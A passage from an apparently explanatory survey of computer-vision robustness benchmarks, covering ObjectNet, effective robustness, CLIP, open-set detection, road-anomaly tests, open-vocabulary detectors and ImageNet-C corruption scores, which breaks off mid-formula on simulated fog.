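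People who post a picture of a chair usually show it upright, in a room where one would expect it. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues set out to remove such regularities. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app told each worker which object to find and whether to take it to the kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom. An animated box on the phone's screen then showed one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles, and the worker lined up the object with the box. Workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have led them to choose typical-looking objects.

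The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000 of them. Nearly a quarter of the pictures showed a screen, because workers who didn't have the right object had photographed an image of one. The final set covers 313 classes, all objects that a person can safely move around indoors, and 113 of these classes are also in ImageNet.

On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a standard network from 2016, got 29% right. In a preliminary test with seven people, human accuracy was about 95%. Training the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy only to 50%.

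Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual positions and rooms. For each class, they ranked the backgrounds, rotations and camera angles by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over the classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But ranking conditions by their results produces a gap even when the differences are random. ObjectNet has about 160 images per class, or 40 for each of the four backgrounds. If a model recognises a class 29% of the time whatever the background, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence for how much each condition contributed, although the overall drop doesn't depend on it.

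Clutter is another possible cause. ObjectNet's makers describe the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, but other things in the room are often visible. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, cropped each image to the labelled object and found that accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points for all six models tested. A later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), reports a gain of 10 to 15 points, measured against the original ObjectNet results, which were higher than its own full-image results. For bananas, accuracy was 26.9% on full images and 70.3% on crops. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced a family of models trained on larger datasets, also reports clear gains from cropping.

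Even so, the crops didn't close the gap to ImageNet. Cropping also relied on boxes that showed where the object was, which a robot looking for a banana wouldn't have, so accuracy on full images is closer to what the robot would achieve. Accuracy on crops is better evidence of how models handle unusual positions. Label errors seem to matter less. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 images (2.3%) in the shared classes have a wrong label.

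### Effective robustness

A better ImageNet model usually also does better on ImageNetV2, so a high score there doesn't show that a model copes unusually well with new images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore compares each model with what its original accuracy predicts. If $\beta$ is the trend that ordinary models follow, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

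$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big).$$

If $\beta$ is the ImageNetV2 line, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should reach 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

A model's effective robustness can also rise when its accuracy falls. Suppose a developer changes how the 80% model is trained, and its accuracy falls to 70% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to 60% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 57.5% on ImageNetV2 for the changed model, so its effective robustness is 2.5 points even though it makes more mistakes on both sets. For this reason the paper also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data, which is −8.6 points in this example. In a comparison of 204 models, few methods for improving robustness raised both measures, and none raised both by much.

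The steady relation between old and new accuracy extends beyond ImageNetV2. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, across different model designs, training-set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some software corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Where the relation holds, a developer who has tested a few models at a site can predict fairly well how another will do there. But the relation differs from site to site, and the developer can't work it out from the benchmark alone.

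### What CLIP changed

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It classifies a photograph by checking which class name fits it best, so it can classify ImageNet images zero-shot. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Radford, Kim and colleagues, introduced CLIP and compared it with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. The table also includes a more recent zero-shot model from *Perception Encoder* (2025), by Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta.

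| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet, shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

The line fitted to models' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on this line, while CLIP is 5.7 points above it, a difference called effective robustness. On ObjectNet, CLIP scores almost 40 points higher than ResNet-101.

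The variety of CLIP's training images seems to be the main reason for its robustness. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) recounts earlier experiments that tested other explanations, including training set size, the use of language and the training objective. None of these accounted for the robustness. An explanation based on variety fits the cross-dataset tests, in which each dataset's narrow selection of images limited what a model could learn.

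Effective robustness somewhat overstates CLIP's robustness, because the line is based mostly on models trained on ImageNet. Those models are familiar with ImageNet's data, and their accuracy on it may partly reflect its labelling habits. ImageNet is a new dataset for zero-shot CLIP, so some of CLIP's distance from the line may reflect a low ImageNet score, as with VOC's small drop in the 2011 tests. This matters little for ObjectNet, where CLIP got more than twice as many images right as ResNet-101.

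The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy has largely closed. Perception Encoder even scores higher on ObjectNet, though the two scores are only roughly comparable because the ObjectNet test covers 113 everyday classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them hard to tell apart.

The gap on ImageNetV2 has narrowed but not disappeared, and is 5.2 points for Perception Encoder. The zero-shot and web-pretrained models that Guo tested in 2026 averaged about 79% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, where the old trend line predicts 67.5%. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 may be approaching a limit set by its labels. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) reported that the best ImageNet models had already reached 80.5%. Guo looked at the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong and found that 67% of them had a wrong label.

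### Test images in the training data

A model trained on billions of web images may have seen the test images during training. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that anyone can search a training set for copies. Testers have to remove the border before testing a model. Barbu and colleagues also forbade training on the images, but neither measure can prevent the images from leaking into training data.

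Copies of test images in CLIP's training data do not explain its results. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They found no ObjectNet images, as expected, because they had gathered the training data before ObjectNet came out. Newer models' training data may include ObjectNet images, which have been online since 2019.

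The training data may also contain pictures that merely resemble the test images, such as a chair lying on its side. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed web images until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of its success.

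It is reasonable to train a product on images similar to ObjectNet's, since a household robot that has learned from many overturned chairs will recognise them better. But ObjectNet then measures how well the robot handles familiar situations, and a developer who wants to know how it handles unfamiliar ones needs a newer test set.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

ObjectNet varies the position of objects, but the objects come from the homes of Mechanical Turk workers. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services and a publicly available ResNet-101 on photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of household items from around the world that lists each family's income. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500.

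DeVries and colleagues give two main reasons. Items with the same name can look different, as dish soap does across countries, and they can appear in different places, as when a toothbrush is found outside a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) identifies the differences class by class. Between low- and high-income homes, nappies differ most in colour, shape and texture, while kitchen sinks differ most in shape, pose and background. A test that only rotated sinks from wealthy homes would miss most of these differences.

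Progress on ImageNet has not removed these gaps. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested nearly 100 models on household photographs from around the world. Accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between regions, even for CLIP models, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. The best models had improved in every region, but most where accuracy was already high. Retraining the last layer on more representative images removed over two thirds of the gap, which suggests the models had learned useful features for these objects but not how to connect those features to the right names.

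### WILDS and the fifth hospital

In Camelyon17, one of the ten datasets in WILDS, the task is to decide whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The images come from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the same kind of tumour can appear in different colours. Koh and colleagues trained models on images from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth.

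The standard model was right on 93.2% of new squares from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. A laboratory that bought the system based on the first figure could get more than four times as many errors as it expected.

Two design choices make the drop larger than it might be at a typical hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its images looked most different from the others. The 93.2% was also measured on squares from the same slides as the training squares, so the model had already trained on tissue from those patients with the same staining.

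Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, although only the random starting point had changed. This may be one reason Miller and colleagues found a weak relation between old and new accuracy on this dataset. When training runs of the same model differ this much, a hospital can't rely on the model's ranking elsewhere and has to test the particular trained copy it will use.

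When Koh and colleagues added a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training set, average accuracy at that hospital rose from 70.3% to 82.9%.

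## Tests with objects outside the label set

Researchers used ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and WILDS to test models on new images, but scored the models only on classes in their label sets. Open-set tests add objects outside those label sets. A model may mislabel these objects, report them as unknown or overlook them.

### Why classifiers are confident about unknown objects

A classifier with $K$ classes usually calculates a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to percentages with the softmax function:

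$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one across the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Suppose a classifier has labels only for cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and its camera records a deer. The deer's legs and raised neck look slightly like a person, so the scores are 1 for car, 5 for pedestrian and 2 for bicycle. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7%.

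The 93.6% means only that the deer looks more like a pedestrian than like a car or a bicycle. If all three scores were 10 lower (−9, −5 and −8), the percentages would be the same. Low scores for every class could indicate that none of them fits well, but softmax discards that information.

Rejecting every answer below some confidence, say 90%, would not solve the problem. The classifier would still accept the deer as a pedestrian. It would also reject a cyclist who scores 1, 4 and 4, which gives 49% each for pedestrian and bicycle, even though both are on its list. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones and notes that unknown inputs need not produce low confidence.

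According to the survey, a "background" class is also insufficient. This class lets a classifier label an object "none of these", but the classifier learns it from a limited set of examples, so it is prone to the negative-set bias that Torralba and Efros found in car detectors.

### The open-set problem

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), gave the problem its formal definition. In their terms, classification means choosing among given classes, while recognition means picking out some known classes from a much larger number of unknown ones. "Unknown" must therefore always be a possible answer. They measure how open a test is by counting classes:

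$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}|+|\text{target classes}|}}.$$

A test of VOC's twenty classes has an openness of zero if the images show only those classes, and 37% if they also show 60 unlisted classes. Openness doesn't depend on how often the unlisted objects appear or how much they resemble the listed ones, though both affect the number of errors.

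Scheirer and colleagues explain the errors with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a flat boundary through the space of image features. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, however little it resembles any dog in the training data, so a raccoon may become a dog. They call the region far from all training examples open space, and define the risk of labelling it as

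$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier answers "dog" and 0 otherwise, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large region that contains both $O$ and the training dogs. The open-set problem is to find the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. A very tight boundary around the training dogs would reject unusual dogs, and a loose one would accept raccoons.

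*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale, 2016) applied this idea to neural networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. OpenMax provably limits open space risk, but this guarantee covers only inputs far from the training examples. If a zebra's features fall among those of the training horses, the guarantee doesn't prevent the classifier from calling it a horse.

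### VOC detectors and the elephant

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, proposed the first formal open-set test for object detectors. They trained detectors on VOC's twenty classes and tested them with objects from other classes. In one example, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, labeled elephants "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. RetinaNet, another standard detector, returned a false "cow" with a confidence of 0.77.

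These detectors can return nothing, but their ways of doing so are unreliable. Faster R-CNN has a background output as well as the twenty classes. Background often scores higher than the correct class even for listed objects, so evaluations ignore the background score and use each class score separately. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so all twenty scores can be low, but its training doesn't ensure that they are low for objects absent from training. YOLOv2 first rates how likely a box is to contain a listed object. Dhamija and colleagues found that many unlisted objects also got a high rating, so YOLOv2 was detecting objects in general.

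Average precision (AP) doesn't distinguish these errors from other false positives, because VOC's rules treat a box on an unlisted object like a box on a bare wall. Averaging over classes also shrinks their effect on the score. If unlisted animals lower the AP for cows by 10 points and affect no other class, the mean over VOC's twenty classes falls by only half a point.

To measure the errors directly, Dhamija and colleagues proposed a metric now known as wilderness impact. It compares a detector's precision $P$ on images of known objects with its precision after testers add images of unknown ones:

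$$\text{WI}=\frac{P_{\text{known}}}{P_{\text{known}+\text{unknown}}}-1.$$

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections on the known images and 80 are correct. On the added images it makes 25 more, all false. Precision falls from 80% to 64%, and the wilderness impact is 0.25, or one new false detection for every four detections on the known images. If the testers had added twice as many similar images, the wilderness impact would have been 0.5. The measure is therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same images, but it doesn't give the error rate to expect on a street.

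The results also depend on which unknown objects are used. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, 2024) notes that the standard test trains a detector on one varied set of everyday photographs, such as VOC, and tests it on another, such as COCO. This covers only a small part of the situations a detector could encounter. For example, a detector that ignores elephants in such photographs may still label a fallen mattress as a car.

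### Rejecting an object and overlooking it

A detector that returned nothing for any elephant would have a wilderness impact of zero. That is the right result for someone searching for pictures of cows, but a car's detector needs to report an elephant on the road, even if only as an "unknown object".

Many detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying each region. As Inkawhich points out, an unknown object that the first stage doesn't propose with enough confidence never reaches the classifier, so a better way of rejecting unknown classes can't help. Training can make this worse. If the training images contain wheelchairs that nobody labelled, the detector learns to treat wheelchairs as background, and VOC's scoring rules reward it for doing so.

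Early open-set studies did not measure this failure. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) criticises their metrics, including wilderness impact, for measuring only how accurately a detector finds known objects. Measuring how many unknown objects it finds requires labels for them, which VOC and COCO don't fully provide. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (Liang, 2023) therefore introduces two test sets for detectors trained on VOC, one with only unknown objects and one with both known and unknown objects.

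Labelling every unknown object also requires deciding what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* raises the question of whether a car's tyres do. A later version, *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), avoids much of this difficulty by looking only for unknown members of a known broad class, such as unlisted species of animal. This suits a wildlife camera, but unknown objects on a road may not belong to any known broad class.

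### Unknown objects on the road

Two benchmarks test how well models detect unknown objects in street scenes. In both, a model gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. Most of the tested models were trained on Cityscapes.

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, made most of their test images by pasting objects into scenes. For the part called Static, they took objects from twelve VOC classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and boats, and placed them in Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and positions, though mammals were more likely to appear in the lower half of the picture and birds in the upper half. For another part, they pasted in new objects from the web every three months so that developers could not tune their methods to a fixed set. The third part uses real photographs from the Lost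 and Found dataset, which show small hazards in side streets and car parks.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 images from the web with 26 types of unlisted object, including animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, of objects on the road such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only the road area is scored in RoadObstacle21, and the task is to find anything that isn't drivable, whether or not it belongs to a known class.

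Both benchmarks report average precision (AP) over pixels and the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. The table gives the first results. "Softmax" is the simplest method and treats low softmax confidence as a sign of an anomaly. Random scores would have an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels.

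| Test set | Random AP | Softmax AP | Softmax false-positive rate | Best AP in the first comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 2.5% | 12.9% | 39.8% | 62.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.3% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 34.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 85.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 85.1% |

Softmax did better than chance in every test but was far from usable. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Lost and Found, it would have to flag almost half of the other pixels.

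Success on pasted objects did not carry over to real ones. The method that looks for unusual features inside the network scored 62.1% on Static but only 4.3% on Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the very small objects in the real images and partly to streets that look different from those in Cityscapes. The pasting itself also seems to have made objects easier for this method to detect. Between March and June 2019 the team made its web objects blend in better, and the method's score fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects changed too, but softmax scored almost the same both times, so the new objects were probably not much harder in general.

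Maximised entropy, the best method in the first SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, was trained on additional images of objects outside the Cityscapes classes. It learned to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes for these objects. On RoadObstacle21 its false-positive rate was only 0.8%, but obstacles make up so few of the pixels that about 73% of those it flagged at the same setting were ordinary road.

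Pixel scores also give large objects more weight, so a cow that fills a third of the picture can outweigh dozens of distant boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore also count whole regions. A region counts as found if its overlap with the prediction exceeds a threshold, and the overlap measure doesn't penalise one predicted region for covering two neighbouring obstacles. Even with a lenient threshold of 25%, maximised entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles on RoadObstacle21 and raised 151 false alarms. Averaged over several thresholds, its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 54.2% on this set and 34.5% on RoadAnomaly21.

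Methods have since improved, more clearly in scores for pixels than in scores for whole objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% for pixels on RoadAnomaly21, without retraining the model or using images of unlisted objects. On the public Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes, *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Nandan, 2023) reports an AP of 69.4%, compared with 4.6% for softmax. For whole objects, VL-Anomaly, the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), has F1 scores of 48.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 70.1% on RoadObstacle21.

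Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't guarantee that a system is fit for the road, because its images fall far short of covering every possible anomaly. Like VOC, the benchmark also provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary scenes, since every RoadAnomaly21 image contains at least one anomaly.

### Typing in the list

Newer, open-vocabulary detectors have no fixed label set. A user types a phrase, such as "wheelchair", and the detector looks for image regions whose features match it. These detectors learn from large collections of images and text, much as CLIP does, and can often find objects that older detectors could not. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested several on street photographs into which an image generator had painted objects. Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, had an AP below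 2.5%, much lower than that of any open-vocabulary model tested.

The list is still closed, but the user now writes it, so someone has to think of "mattress" before a car can search for mattresses. The user can instead enter a general phrase such as "object", but the same study found that results differed even between general phrases with similar meanings. Grounding DINO, one of the open-vocabulary detectors, also tended to miss objects in particular parts of a scene, such as the lower right corner of one image.

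The wording of a prompt affects detection even for common objects. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) tested four detectors on 30 COCO classes with several equivalent phrases for each, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". Grounding DINO's AP averaged 83.8% with the best phrase for each class and 60.4% with the worst. For OWLv2, a detector from Google, the figures were 80.2% and 74.8%. In one photograph, OWL-ViT, an earlier Google model, drew the same box around a person for "person" and "human". Its confidence was 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", so a threshold of 0.1 would have kept only the "person" detection.

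These results come only from images that contain the object. In use, most phrases on a long list will describe things that aren't in the image, and the detector should return nothing for them. According to *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), models that locate a described object still tend to treat it as present, and have low accuracy on tests with absent objects or negated descriptions. Look-alikes are another source of false detections. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) reduces these errors by letting the user also give examples of what to ignore.

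Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built a large test that includes absent objects. SAM 3 is a model from Meta that outlines everything matching a short phrase. Its benchmark, SA-Co, contains 207,000 phrases, and many of its image-phrase pairs are "hard negatives", in which the phrase is plausible but the object is absent. Only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 count, so the score, unlike AP, depends on whether a model's confidence values are usable. The main score is

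$$\text{cgF}_1=100\times\text{pmF}_1\times\text{MCC}.$$

$\text{pmF}_1$ measures how well the model outlines objects that are present. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the model decides whether an object is present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

SAM 3 had an MCC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. If half the phrases described absent objects and both kinds of error were equally common, SAM 3 would be wrong 9% of the time and people 3%. At SAM 3's error rate, a robot that checked each frame for 100 absent objects would get about nine false reports per frame. The number should be lower for ordinary lists of objects, because Carion and colleagues chose the hard negatives to be confusing.

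Two design choices reduced the false detections. A separate component of SAM 3 estimates whether the object is anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies the confidence of each detection by that estimate. In a shorter training run, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised the MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and barely changed the quality of the outlines. A model that locates objects well can therefore still be poor at recognising their absence, and more training on images that contain the objects may not fix this.

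Other models did much worse than SAM 3 on SA-Co. SAM 3 scored 55.7 at drawing boxes, compared with 24.5 for a version of OWLv2, 14.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (a general-purpose model from Google) and 3.4 for Grounding DINO. On COCO, Grounding DINO's AP was 45.7% and SAM 3's was 56.4%, so the older benchmark gave little indication of how much they would differ on SA-Co. Part of SAM 3's lead probably comes from its training data, which Meta collected with the same process as the benchmark. The other models' low scores reflect unfamiliar phrases and poor boxes as well as false detections.

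### Does an obstacle need a name?

A car has to avoid a tree stump even if its software can't identify it. Stereo cameras and laser scanners can detect that something rises above the road, and an occupancy map needs no list of classes because it only records which parts of the surrounding space are filled. RoadObstacle21 doesn't depend on a list of classes either. Chan and colleagues added it partly because the borders between classes are vague, and a car has to stop for a rickshaw whether or not the rickshaw counts as a car.

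The argument for naming unknown objects is that the right response depends on what they are. Braking hard for an empty plastic bag on a motorway could cause a collision, while driving over a stone of the same size could wreck the car. A child at the kerb, unlike a post, may run into the road. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery*, 2022) criticise the single label "unknown" because it lumps all such objects together. Their method sorts unknown objects into groups by appearance, without human labels, but knowing an object's group isn't enough to predict how it will move.

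Relying on class labels also has risks. Before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle but kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Detecting objects by geometry has limits too, because stereo matching often fails on glass and shiny surfaces, and small objects cover few pixels. With KITTI's cameras, an object 10 cm high and 50 metres away is about 1.4 pixels tall.

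A car can combine detection and classification by slowing down for any solid object in its path and using the object's class only to decide whether it can slow down less, as for a plastic bag, or must take more care, as for a child. An unknown object then causes an unnecessary stop at worst, provided the sensors detect it. RoadObstacle21 can test the detection but not the classification, because it puts stuffed toys and tree stumps in the same class.

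## Tests that corrupt images in software

A corruption benchmark is a test set that researchers make by damaging existing images in software, for example with noise, blur or artificial fog. They apply one kind of damage at several strengths and measure how much accuracy a model loses at each. Nothing else in the picture changes, so the damage alone explains the loss. However, artificial fog may not affect a model in the same way as real fog. The original labels still apply, so researchers don't have to label the images again.

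### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for later corruption benchmarks with ImageNet-C. They applied fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 standard test images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four "digital" changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 copies of the test set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so the corruptions are not completely isolated. A noisy image, for example, also has slight compression damage.

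*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* discourages developers from training on its fifteen test corruptions. In earlier experiments, training a model on one type of blur had not made it robust to other types, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Developers can tune their models on four additional corruptions instead.

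The main score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The average over all fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second measure, relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images, so it compares only the errors that the corruptions add.

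Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clean images wrong, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% at the five severities of fog. A newer model gets 24% of clean images wrong, and 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80% in fog. The totals in fog are 350 and 265, so the newer model's corruption error is 265/350, or 75.7%. Its relative corruption error is

$$\frac{265-5\times 24}{350-5\times 44}=\frac{145}{130}=111.5\%.$$

The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog adds more mistakes to its total.

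The first real results followed a similar pattern.

| Model | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy on damaged images. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, because it was right on only 56.5% of clean images, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 lost roughly a fifth less than AlexNet. The difference in robustness is clearer between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, because DenseNet-121 did worse on clean images and better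 on damaged ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but the mCE weights all fifteen corruptions equally. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the score, even for a model used in a warehouse robot that will never encounter snow. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds a second set of weights. If a developer cuts a model's error on one corruption by 5 points at every severity, its corruption error falls by 10 points if AlexNet's average error on that corruption is 50%, but by only 5.6 points if AlexNet's is 90%.

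Very strong corruption can also make the labels meaningless. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. If noise has completely erased a whippet, a model that fails to name it has not shown a weakness.

Scores have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C error scores of 19.6 for its model, which learned from images without labels, and 22.7 for Perception Encoder. But other tests still show weaknesses in large recent models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes altered these numbers and lowered accuracy in tasks that relied on them.

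*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE, with 49 corruptions, to models that answer questions about images. On one question set, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table above because the reference model and the task are different.

### Damaged images for object detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same fifteen corruptions to PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. They averaged a detector's AP over all corruptions and severities, then divided by its AP on clean images to find the share of its clean AP that it kept. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN. The last column is for a version also trained on copies of the training images repainted in the textures of randomly chosen paintings.

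| Benchmark | AP, clean images | AP, damaged images | Share kept | AP, damaged images, with repainted training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5% | 48.6% | 60% | 56.2% |
| COCO | 36.3% | 18.2% | 50% | 20.4% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33% | 17.2% |

Michaelis and colleagues link the large performance drop on Cityscapes to its many small objects. VOC's more lenient scoring rule may also explain part of the difference, because a predicted box can still count as correct if image corruption shifts it slightly.

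Adding repainted images to the original training images made the detector rely less on texture. It barely changed clean AP on VOC and Cityscapes and lowered it by 1.7 points on COCO. Training on repainted images alone gave the highest share of clean AP kept on VOC, 73.5%, but AP on both clean and damaged images was lower than with the mixed training set. Like effective robustness, this share can be higher for a worse detector.

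The size of the change in pixel values is a poor predictor of how much a detector's performance drops. Fog and brightness shifts change almost every pixel but leave edges and local patterns intact, and detectors still perform fairly well on them. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but lowers performance much more.

On COCO, giving the detector a stronger image encoder raised AP by about as many points on damaged images as on clean ones, so the share of clean AP that the detector kept on damaged images grew from 50% to 57%. More elaborate components for drawing and classifying boxes raised clean AP but left that share at about 50%. Michaelis and colleagues infer that these components can't recover information the encoder has lost.

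### Stereo video with consistent damage

Simulated corruptions for stereo methods also have to be consistent between the two views and from frame to frame. If software drew snowflakes independently at random in the left and right images, no flake would have a true match in the other view. A real flake appears in both views, with a disparity that depends on its distance, and is slightly lower in the next frame.

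*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with this consistency. It applies 20 corruptions to 2,000 test frames from Spring, a set of computer-generated stereo videos. It covers stereo matching, optical flow (how far each point moves across the image between frames) and scene flow, which combines motion with depth.

The software draws rain and snow as particles that move through the three-dimensional scene, rendering them separately for each camera. Brightness changes are equally strong in both views. Frost stays in place on a lens from frame to frame but differs between the two lenses. Sensor noise is new in every image, as in a real camera.

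Fog thickens with distance. In the standard model, a point with colour $I$ at distance $Z$ appears as

$$I_{\text{fog}}=I\,e^{-\beta Z}+A\left(1-e^{-\beta Z}\right),$$

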